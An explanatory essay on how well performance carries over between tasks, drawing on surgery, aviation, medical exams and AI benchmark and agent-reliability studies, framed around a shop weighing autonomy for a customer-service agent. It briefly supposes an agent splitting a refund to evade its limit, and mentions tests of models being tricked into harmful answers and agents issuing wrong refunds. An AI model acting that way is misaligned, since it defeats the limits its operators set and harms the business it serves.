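| Operation | Lower risk of death with specialisation (95% interval) | Lower risk of death with volume (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a neck artery | 28% (0 to 48) | 18% (−19 to 44) |
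| Heart bypass | 15% (4 to 25) | 35% (24 to 44) |
| Heart valve replacement | 46% (37 to 53) | 22% (7 to 34) |
| Repair of the abdominal aorta | 42% (29 to 53) | 74% (68 to 79) |
| Lung removal, whole or part | 28% (5 to 46) | 4% (−32 to 30) |
| Bladder removal | 41% (8 to 63) | −16% (−72 to 23) |
| Pancreas removal, whole or part | 29% (−52 to 68) | 39% (−22 to 70) |
| Gullet removal | 48% (−17 to 77) | −77% (−261 to 20) |

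The last two operations had the fewest patients, and their intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. For the other six, the benefit ranged from one fewer death per 334 patients for neck artery surgery to one per 36 for aortic surgery.

This is compatible with the Ontario study. Sahni and colleagues' model accounts for differences between hospitals, so it mostly compares surgeons who share the same intensive care unit. Once the effect of that shared care is largely removed, performing other operations no longer seems to help.

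However, the result could also arise because doctors send valve patients to surgeons who are already good with valves, in which case skill leads to specialisation rather than the reverse. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to know whether variety makes its surgeons worse, though it need not matter to a patient choosing a surgeon. Sahni and colleagues expressly avoid advising surgeons to specialise more. Their measure also treats all other operations alike, so bypass operations lower a heart surgeon's specialisation in valves as much as unrelated work would.

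In *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, KC and Staats (2012) measured surgeons' experience with identical and related operations separately. They followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years, starting soon after the introduction of bypass surgery on a beating heart. The older method stops the heart and uses a machine to pump the blood. Each additional beating-heart bypass a surgeon performed was associated with about 0.4% lower odds of death for the next patient. Each related heart operation, such as an ordinary bypass or a valve repair, was associated with about 0.09% lower odds. One related operation was therefore worth a little under a quarter of an identical one, and partial pooling requires a weight of this kind.

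The comparison is more convincing than most because KC and Staats controlled for fixed differences between surgeons, so consistently better surgeons do not distort it. The fraction applies only to these operations, but it shows that two tasks can have only some causes of success in common, even when the same person does both on the same organ for the same disease.

### The same operation, another hospital

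Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania work at several hospitals, so researchers can compare how the same surgeon does the same operation at different hospitals. Huckman and Pisano analysed more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in their 2003 working paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, which they published in revised form in 2006. In an average three-month period, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals.

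Huckman and Pisano found that when surgeons had recently done more bypasses at a hospital, their patients there had a lower risk of death. An increase of one standard deviation went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points, compared with an average predicted risk of 1.8%. The same increase at other hospitals went with a fall of only 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an example chosen because it was extreme, one surgeon lost 0.7% of his patients at his main hospital and 6.8% at another. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the second rate was still five times the first.

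They consider two explanations. A surgeon may work better with a familiar team and equipment, or a hospital may give its busiest surgeons the best nurses and anaesthetists. When they adjusted for a surgeon's influence, measured by the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses, the difference between the effects of experience at the hospital and experience elsewhere became statistically uncertain. The abstract of the 2006 version, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, reports preliminary evidence for familiarity. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, also supports the familiarity explanation. For two heart procedures, she found 10% to 14% fewer deaths for each additional standard deviation of past work shared between the doctor who did the procedure and the doctors who cared for the patient afterwards.

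Some of a surgeon's quality does seem to carry over between hospitals. In Huckman and Pisano's data, a surgeon's recent death rate across all hospitals predicted deaths at any one of them, so a poor record elsewhere is still a warning. KC and Staats found that experience with the new bypass helped only at the hospital where the surgeon gained it, while experience with related operations helped almost equally wherever the surgeon gained it. Perhaps the new operation depended more on a practised team, while surgeons learned general lessons about the heart from the related ones. That would fit the idea of a shared cause, but KC and Staats did not observe what the surgeons learned.

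Companies that sell AI agents often present results from other customers. If the shop's supplier reports a low error rate on refunds at another retailer, the agent there used different tools, followed a different returns policy and handed difficult cases to different people. The shop should therefore treat the supplier's record as evidence about a related decision and not count those refunds among its own trials.

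### From one patient to the next

Performance can vary even within one kind of work. In the 1960s, medical educators began to test clinical reasoning with written patient cases, scoring each question and test the examinee chose. According to *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, scores on different cases correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2. *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a trial of a method for presenting cases, gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Educators call this weak correlation "case specificity". *Clinical Reasoning* adds that performance depends on circumstances such as fatigue, the team and the previous patient, even when the medical content is the same.

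A low correlation between two cases does not make a test useless. If every pair of cases correlates at r, the scores on two separate sets of k cases correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between cases is r = 0.2, sixteen cases are enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for examinations. At r = 0.1, it takes 36 cases. Many varied cases can therefore show who is better on average, which is why *Assessing Clinical Reasoning* advises teachers to test repeatedly in different clinical contexts.

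But an average is much worse at predicting a single case. At r = 0.2, the average of sixteen cases has a correlation of only 0.4 with the score on the next one. Even a perfect measurement of the average would have a correlation of 0.45, the square root of 0.2. The shop's joint record for all twelve classes has the same limit.

Skill probably carries over more than the low correlations suggest. Experts disagreed about how best to treat the same paper patient and gave different credit for the same step, which made the scores noisy, and noisy scores correlate weakly even when the underlying skills are closely related. The examinees also had similar training, so there were fewer differences to detect. Correlations also don't measure the general standard of care. If every doctor handles nearly all cases safely, a hospital can trust them all even if it can't rank them.

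### Pilots new to an aircraft, and to each other

If pilots' experience on other aircraft carried over fully to a new type, those new to the type would have no more accidents than anyone else. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. It reports hours in the aircraft type for 30 of the first officers, who are second in command. Thirteen had fewer than 500 hours in the type, including four with fewer than 100, although half of all first officers in the study had more than 5,110 hours in total.

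This means little without knowing how many first officers on safe flights were equally new. The NTSB collected figures for 1,649 first officers who flew for four airlines on one day in 1993, counting only hours in the same aircraft type and position. The first officers in the accidents had less experience than those at one large airline but about as much as those at another, so the agency could not draw a conclusion.

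Total flying hours are also hard to interpret. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* reports that 96% of the first officers in 50 accidents between 1991 and 2010 had at least 2,000 hours. But airlines hired few first officers with less experience, so this figure does not show that such experience is useless for preventing accidents.

The NTSB's evidence on crews who were new to each other is stronger. Of the 16 accidents with information on this point, seven happened on the captain and first officer's first flight together. Such flights made up an estimated 2.8% to 10.5% of all flights at the four airlines. Even at 10.5%, the probability of seven or more in 16 by chance is less than one in a thousand. Even if none of the other 21 accidents, for which investigators had no information, happened on a first flight together, the share would be 19%. In an earlier NASA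 simulator study that the NTSB cites, crews who had recently flown together also made fewer serious errors. As with the heart surgeons, part of the skill seems to belong to the team.

Concern about inexperienced crews was already widespread. Flight Safety Foundation (1991) discussed an accident in which the first officer of an inexperienced crew began the takeoff or landing at the controls and the aircraft ran off the runway. Rules the FAA adopted in 1995 require airline pilots who are new to an aircraft type to fly 100 hours in it within 120 days of qualifying, to consolidate what they have learned. At least one of the two pilots on a flight must normally have 75 hours in the type. If the first officer has fewer than 100, an ordinary captain must make the takeoffs and landings in difficult conditions, such as strong crosswinds or slippery runways.

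Under these rules, other flying can't replace experience in the type, which is reasonable but goes further than the NTSB's comparison. The rules don't address the comparison's clearer finding, since they still allow two experienced pilots who have never met to fly together.

### When similarity does harm

Experience with one task can also worsen performance on another, which psychologists call negative transfer. For example, people who switch to a keyboard with a few keys in different places often press the wrong ones. The risk is greatest when two situations look alike but call for different actions, so pilots who alternate between similar aircraft are an obvious group to study.

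Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens tested a worst case, in which a pilot flies only one of two aircraft types for up to six months and then has to fly the other without a refresher. They first listed the differences between the aircraft, then tested the manoeuvres where those differences seemed most likely to cause mistakes, such as an engine failure or an abandoned landing. Parts of their study, *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types* (2005), appear in PRISM Solutions' *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014).

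Lyall and Wickens found only a few cases of negative transfer, with more after the longer gap. They used a looser statistical standard than usual, which made small effects easier to find. Most of the trouble in the manoeuvres came from one difference in the procedure for an engine failure during takeoff, which also changed the procedure for an abandoned landing. They recommended making the procedures the same. The two aircraft types came from one manufacturer and had much in common, so this result supports sharing pilots between such aircraft, but not between aircraft in general.

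Pilots also move between less similar aircraft. The captain who was flying Asiana Airlines Flight 214 when it crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had nearly 10,000 hours in other aircraft and was still training on the Boeing 777. He had spent about ten years on the Airbus A320, whose automatic control of engine power works differently. A newspaper article reprinted by PRISM Solutions also blames an old habit for the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, in which the captain pulled back on the controls as the aircraft was about to stall. The official investigation attributed his reaction to surprise and confusion instead. Individual accidents are weak evidence here, because an investigator can nearly always find an earlier habit that resembles the mistake.

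Alternating between aircraft can also weaken a pilot's sense of what is normal. In 2009, the first officer of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne entered a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The computer calculated speeds and engine power for a much lighter aircraft, and nobody noticed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway before it climbed. Australian investigators pointed out that a speed that is wrong for one variant can be right for another, so crews who fly several variants may find it harder to spot an implausible number.

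Aircraft with the same name can also differ. Code7700, a website for business-jet pilots, quotes a saying about the Gulfstream III: "If you've flown one gee three, you've flown one gee three." Even aircraft with consecutive serial numbers can have radios and navigation systems in different places. According to the site, pilots who change aircraft have few problems with the handling but many with the cockpit equipment and procedures.

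The shop could create a similar problem for its agent. Suppose the command "close" ends a conversation in one tool and deletes the customer's account in another. An agent may have closed thousands of conversations correctly, and that record with "close" could make the second tool dangerous. Like Lyall and Wickens, the shop should remove the difference, or at least rename the command, before it collects more data.

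### Looking for the shared cause in advance

A shared cause is easy to name once the results are known. If pancreatic patients had done badly in hospitals busy with lung surgery, someone could have put it down to the two operations having no surgeons in common. Such an explanation is useful only if it can be used to predict results. Lyall and Wickens came closest to testing this, because they wrote down where they expected trouble before looking for it. They mostly did not find it, so even a careful list of differences can lead people to expect more trouble than there is.

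The surgical studies also did not assign patients at random. Busy hospitals tend to be in cities, and referring doctors may choose surgeons by reputation. Patients who are well enough to travel may go to famous hospitals, while the sickest may have to go there. Adjusting for age and recorded illnesses removes only part of the resulting bias. Having many studies does not help much, because studies with the same bias will agree with one another. *Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery*, a review, found a link between hospital volume and results in 349 studies, or 86.6% of those it covered.

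The shop can run the experiment that hospitals can't, by giving the agent 2,000 invented requests and withholding the courier's tracking records from a randomly chosen half. Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 8% for both small refunds and replacements but stays at 1% for address changes. Then refunds and replacements both depend on the tracking records, and a fault in those records would cause errors in both at once. The shop could repeat the test by withholding the customer's order history, or the written returns policy, to see which classes of request fail together.

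## Benchmark comparisons: does an AI's score in one field predict its score in another?

Surgeons are hard to compare because few of them perform every operation and nobody assigns them patients at random. AI models are easier to compare because researchers have run hundreds of them on the same tests, or "benchmarks". They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and check whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

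To compare two tests, researchers calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no such relationship, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. For more tests, they use factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis to find a single underlying quantity that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, the usual measure of how much the models' scores differ. If one quantity accounts for most of the variance, researchers call it a general factor. If every pair among five tests correlates at r, the strongest component explains (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, which is 90% if r is 0.875 and 20% even if the tests have nothing in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904 to explain people's test scores, and in people it typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance.

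### The general factor in AI scores

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the published scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five of his main tests: a broad knowledge exam called MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming exercises and graduate-level science. One factor explained 90% of the variance in their scores.

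Yet the programming exercises had almost no correlation (0.04) with MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge exam that was not among the five. That figure is weak evidence that the two skills are separate. Krakauer accepted any pair of tests with at least five models in common, and MMLU-Pro did not exist when the early models came out, so the comparison covers only recent models. Those models probably all did well on the programming exercises, with scores too similar to show much correlation.

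The 90% figure also partly reflects progress over time, because later models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of Krakauer's five tests. When he removed this trend, the general factor still explained 77%, so progress over time does not account for most of it.

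Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening. On four of the tests, it explained 79% of the variance among models released before March 2023, 92% among those from the next year, 80% among those from April to September 2024, and 64% among later ones, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. But the groups are small, with three, eight, seven and four models respectively. With only three models, the first component must explain at least half of the variance, even if the scores are random. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group is too small to confirm a second factor. When he instead added the models one by one in order of release, the factor's share stayed above 90%.

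Krakauer subtracts the general factor from the scores and sees more evidence of specialisation in what remains, where seven of the ten correlations between tests are negative. The subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. The five tests count almost equally in the factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

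The factor's size also depends on the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% of the variance across ten popular benchmarks and 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) at almost 70%, with up to three factors detectable. In *CogBattery* (2026), which tested 54 models on human cognitive tasks, the first component explained only 39%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that found three related abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Popular benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and code, so a strong factor across them may not predict how well a model recognises an impostor who wants to change a customer's login email.

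### Subjects that don't follow the general factor

Xie and colleagues, whose correlations between exam subjects appear in the section on statistics, also measured how closely models' scores in each subject track a general ability. They had answers from 4,272 models, mostly small and older open models that hobbyists and companies had adapted from a few originals. In many of the 56 subjects, including most of those in psychology, history, law and medicine, the models' ranking correlated above 0.98 with their ranking by general ability.

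The clearest exception was college mathematics, at 0.44, followed by global facts (0.70), abstract algebra and machine learning (0.85 each), high school mathematics (0.89), moral scenarios (0.90) and high school physics (0.91). Luck probably explains some of these results. Each question offers four answers, and most models got most questions wrong in high school mathematics and abstract algebra, so guessing affected their scores.

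The exceptions still matter for pooling. When Xie and colleagues forced all subjects to share one ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, a problem that partial pooling avoided. The models that fell furthest had done especially well in subjects such as moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics.

If general ability explains most of the agreement between tests, a specialised test may add little to a measure of general ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four tests of common sense and eight tasks that seem to need it. They checked whether the common-sense scores improved predictions for a new family of models, beyond what the models' size and other test scores already showed. The scores helped most in predicting how well models work out what someone wrongly believes and judge whether events are physically plausible,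 but hardly helped with sarcasm. Tests of social common sense predicted social tasks no better than other tests did. The eight tasks are small, with 31 to about 200 questions each, so the study could have missed moderate effects. Still, as with lung and pancreatic surgery, the similarity of two activities was a poor guide to how well performance in one predicted performance in the other.

### From exam questions to agent work

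The shop's agent has to look up orders, use tools and respond to customers over several turns, which few exam questions require. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models' scores on general tests with their scores on agent benchmarks. These included SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software, and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. Six models that scored 86 to 88 on MMLU, one of the general tests, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly on a programming test but very well in both kinds of customer service.

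Qin and colleagues conclude that general test scores poorly predict how well models do agent work. They were promoting their own test, however, and they took the general scores from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the agent scores from the finished versions. Much of the training between the two versions aims at agent work, so it can change how the models rank, which makes the comparison less reliable.

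The second handicap is restricted range. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it predicts much less. Suppose two tests correlate at r across all models, and a researcher looks only at a group whose scores on the first test have a fraction u of the full spread. If the scores follow bell curves, the correlation in that group is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

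If the correlation is 0.9 across all models, it falls to 0.38 among models whose scores have a fifth of the spread. In a sample of six such models, chance alone would make the correlation negative about one time in four.

Selecting which models to list can also reverse a correlation. If a leaderboard lists only models whose two scores add up to about 170, a model with 90 on the first test has about 80 on the second, and one with 80 on the first has about 90 on the second. The two scores would then be strongly negatively correlated on the leaderboard, even if they rise together across all models.

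Researchers who want to know whether abilities are related should therefore include weak models as well as strong ones. But the shop will choose among a few similar top models, so the correlation among those models is the relevant one. A correlation of 0.9 across all models would only help it rule out weak models, which it would avoid anyway.

General tests predict agent scores better when the questions are chosen well. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched 19 ordinary tests, with nearly 60,000 questions, for small sets that best predicted the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks. They repeatedly left one model out, used the others to choose questions and fit a formula, then predicted the missing model's score. With about 100 questions, the predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average, and the predicted rankings correlated with the actual ones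 at above 0.80. So agent work draws on abilities that ordinary questions can measure, although a test's overall score may not show it.

Tests that resemble the work still predict performance on it better. The rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of visual understanding for agents, correlated at only 0.44 to 0.67 with those on three general tests. But the rankings on its spatial planning questions correlated at 0.90 with those on an interactive benchmark in which agents act in a simulated physical world.

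### A ranking is not a permission

Even if the correlation were nearly perfect, the shop could not tell from it whether its agent can act alone. Here are the error rates of five invented models on three of the shop's decision classes.

| Model | Answering a question | Changing a login email | Cancelling an unshipped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 34% | 0.2% |
| B | 4% | 29% | 0.1% |
| C | 3% | 24% | 0.2% |
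| D | 2% | 17% | 0.1% |
| E | 1% | 9% | 0.2% |

The models' error rates on answering questions and on changing logins have a correlation of 0.99. A shop that knew only how well the models answer questions could correctly pick E as the best for login changes, but E would still mishandle one in eleven of them. Error rates on answering questions and on cancelling orders have a correlation of zero, yet every model could safely cancel orders. The correlation shows whether the models rank in a similar order on both classes, but permission depends on how often a given model fails.

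A researcher can use a correlation to predict a model's score, but the prediction is rarely precise enough. If models' scores on the second test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error of the prediction is 15 × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. At 0.916, the median correlation between subjects in Xie and colleagues' data, the error is 6 points. At 0.99 it is 2 points, twice the 1% failure rate the shop allows. An error of half a point would require a correlation above 0.999. The error can be smaller among models that are all close to a perfect score, but the shop would need data on such models to know. Song and colleagues' average error of just under 4 points is impressive for comparing models, but with an error that size, an agent predicted to fail 1% of the time could easily fail 5% of the time.

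An average benchmark score applies only to the mix of tasks it was measured on. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

Image recognition researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new version of a famous photo test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models that did better on the old photos generally also did better on the new ones, but their accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on many kinds of unfamiliar data, including satellite and wildlife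 images. Researchers can use this relationship to estimate how much accuracy a new model will lose on unfamiliar data, but only after testing other models on both kinds of data.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, but it reported exceptions, such as slides of human tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data, and argued that earlier studies had missed this because they examined a biased selection of models. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues showed that errors in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relationship. The 2021 pattern is therefore common, but nobody can assume that it holds for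 a new kind of data without checking.

### Predicting tasks that no agent has tried

To predict a failure rate, the shop needs to know how hard the new decision is as well as how good the agent is. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate both for coding agents, with a method that examiners use to score people. They give an ability score to each model and each kind of surrounding software, and a difficulty score to each task. The logarithm of the odds of success is the sum of the two ability scores minus the difficulty score. To estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted, they use its description, its tests and a correct solution.

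In the invented table, every model's odds of failure are about ten times as high for login changes as for answers. A new model that gets 0.5% of answers wrong should therefore get about 4.8% of login changes wrong. To lower its failure rate on login changes to 1%, it would have to get only 0.1% of answers wrong.

Ge and colleagues measure accuracy by how often their method gives a successful attempt a higher probability of success than a failed one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The simple guess in the table uses only an average success rate, either the agent's or the task's. The practical ceiling comes from the same kind of model fitted with the answers included.

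| What the method had not seen | Simple guess | Ge and colleagues' method | Practical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of a known model and known software | 0.84–0.85 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |
| New tasks in a familiar benchmark | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| A whole new benchmark | 0.57–0.64 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.91 |

The predictions become less accurate as the work becomes less familiar. All four benchmarks consist of programming tasks, so moving from refunds to account security could be a bigger change than any in the table. The method also needs a correct solution for each task, which the shop has for invented cases but not for new customer requests. The measure tests only whether likely successes rank above likely failures, so a method could score well and still underestimate every failure rate. The predictions would help the shop decide which cases to test or review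 first, but they don't justify ending the review.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about judging a model and its software separately, although the good result for new combinations suggests that the shop could do so. The paper analyses 22 agent benchmarks and calculates what share of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences in performance. The share was 94% to 99% for complete agents, with model and software fixed, but 15% to 84%, depending on the benchmark, for models regardless of software. Changing the software could alter which tasks a model solved even if its overall score did not improve.

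These results conflict less than they seem to. In Ge and colleagues' test of new combinations, the simple guess scored 0.84 to 0.85 using information about how hard the tasks were but none about the agent. Most of the predictive success therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and the order of the models could still change with the software.

Hardy and colleagues also calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10 if the tests used no more kinds of software than before. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for someone who wants to compare models across varied work. Varied benchmarks help the shop choose a model, but to decide on permission it has to test the complete agent on each kind of decision.

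### How complex a task agents can handle in each field

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) tried to turn benchmark results directly into levels of autonomy. They sorted tasks from 43 benchmarks by field of work and collected records of agents attempting them. They split each attempt into meaningful steps and used the number of steps as the complexity of the task. They defined an agent's autonomy in a field as the highest complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. This is closer to what the shop needs than a correlation, because it sets a minimum success rate.

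Even in software engineering, where agents did best and tests are most plentiful, success fell sharply as complexity rose. Outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks contained few or no tasks above complexity 6, so a low level in those fields may reflect missing tests rather than weak agents. Legal work made up 0.3% of the benchmark tasks and management 1.4%. Across fields, agents were worse at finding information and dealing with other people than at reasoning and producing output. Customer service involves both of these weaker skills.

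One weakness of the definition is that it takes the highest level an agent passes, even if the agent fails a lower one. This can happen, since agents had trouble finding information and working with others, particularly on simpler tasks. The shop should therefore require success at every level up to the limit. It would also need a much stricter threshold than the 80% in Wang and colleagues' worked example, which allows one failure in five. Their advice to split a task that is too complex into simpler ones is still useful. An agent that can't reliably handle a whole complaint may still be able to find the order and draft a reply, and a person can then decide on the refund.

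### Good scores and good behaviour

The general factor describes competence, but the shop also has to know whether its agent keeps to its limits. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, 2026) compared four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. Across seven models, scores on a test of judging other agents' actions and a test of refusing harmful tasks correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Seven models were too few to establish a trade-off, and even with 18 the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.48.

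After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang found no link between three of the safety scores and success in simulated customer service. The one strong link was a correlation of 0.72 between the test of refusing harmful tasks and a test of whether models can be tricked into answering harmful requests. Both measure whether a model helps with something harmful, so some dispositions seem to carry over between similar situations. But neither test covers whether a model that refuses to help a criminal might still split a refund into smaller ones to get around its limit.

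## Controlled tests of AI models: where a good record misleads

Benchmark tables compare many models under one set of conditions, so they can't show how far a shop can trust one agent's record once conditions change. Researchers test this by taking one agent and changing one thing, such as the wording of a request or the model version. In other experiments, they train a single bad habit into a model and look for misconduct elsewhere, to test whether disposition belongs to the agent as a whole.

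### The same task, ten times

The simplest experiment repeats a task without changing anything. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using an agent built on GPT-5 that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They ran it ten times on each task in a standard set. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

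They also ran agents built on three models three times per task, under several conditions.

| Model | Succeeds in a single run | Succeeds in all three runs | All three, with clearer instructions | All three, with cosmetic changes to the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 55.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 35.5% |

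A supplier that counts a task as a success if any of ten attempts succeeds could advertise a 78% success rate for an agent that succeeds in about 58% of single runs. The 58% is a fair estimate of the agent's success rate across many tasks, but it doesn't show which tasks are safe to leave to the agent. When the GPT-5 agent completed a task once, it had about a 79% chance (45.4/57.6) of completing the same task in both of two further runs. If the shop tests 300 invented requests once each and sends every kind of request that failed to its staff, some of the kinds it leaves to the agent will have passed by luck.

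Language models choose their words partly at random. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller open models, two became more reliable and one became less so. Clearer instructions helped more. The team used the program that scored the results to rewrite each task so that it spelled out what counted as success. Part of the gain therefore came from telling the agent what the program checked. The shop can do much the same by stating whether the 30-day return period starts with the order or the delivery.

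The cosmetic changes made the Claude agent clearly less reliable, even though they did not affect how the tasks worked. GPT-5's reliability fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

### Rewording the request

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions more systematically in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They divide reliability into four parts: consistency (whether repeated runs end the same way), robustness (how much of its success the agent keeps when conditions change), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how harmfully). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed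 the data format and made tools fail.

Over those two years, reliability rose much more slowly than average success. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks.

Part of this gap comes from how the paper defines consistency. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it four times out of five therefore drops from 1 to 0.36. The definition suits the paper's aim of measuring reliability separately from success, and it may help explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones. But the shop would prefer the improved agent, so it should not assume that the failure rate is unchanged because the reliability score is.

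The agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The tool failures were a mild test because, in the paper's outline of the code, the test program retried each failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. The rewording result matters more for the shop, since customers constantly phrase the same request in different ways. If staff wrote all 299 test messages for small refunds in full sentences, a clean result is weaker evidence of how the agent will handle a customer who types "pls refund, box was empty".

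In the customer-service tasks, every model's most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. Newer models were also better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but not on the general tasks. The shop's agent could use that ability to pass doubtful refunds to a person, but the shop would have to test the ability on refunds specifically.

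### Equal scores, different models

Machine-learning researchers had an explanation for such failures before AI agents existed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image-recognition model many times, changing only the random numbers that started each training run. The models scored almost the same on the usual test photos but differed much more on blurred or pixelated ones. Models that detected eye disease equally well also differed on images from a camera type missing from their training data.

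D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different models can do well on the developer's usual test, and chance decides which one training produces. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog mentions a well-known case in which a model that was supposed to find disease in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Such a model looks competent as long as sicker patients go to certain hospitals.

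Suppose two agents have each issued 299 refunds without an error. One checks the courier's tracking records, while the other approves any claim that includes details. If nearly all customers who give details are honest, the two records look the same. When fraudsters learn to give details, only the second agent starts to fail. Testing both agents on 30 invented fraudsters with detailed stories would probably have shown the difference between them, whereas more refunds from the old mix of customers would not.

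### Right answers that a newer model gets wrong

Replacing the model is a bigger change than rewording a request, though software companies often present it as routine. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested the effect of replacing the model on a task in which it grades, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. The study kept the instructions fixed, switched between successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and compared their grades with human ones.

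Newer versions were not consistently better. With one unchanged set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered the share of grades that matched the human grade from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another unchanged set, on the same passages, it raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1%. The effect of replacing the model therefore depended on the instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often overall than version 3.1, but got 5.7% of the older version's correct grades wrong.

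In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked pairs of small open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, to separate real changes from luck. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. Accuracy improved on 15.3% of the questions but fell on 12.7%. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, whereas an update of Llama improved in law and got worse in physics.

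Cacioli's threshold for a real change, a difference of two correct answers in ten, is too low for some questions. If a model gets a question right half the time, its score will differ by at least that much in about half of all comparisons even if the model has not changed. In a test that shuffled the version labels, the number of Qwen's losses was also within the range expected by chance. But the typical change for Qwen was nine answers out of ten, which is far too large to be luck.

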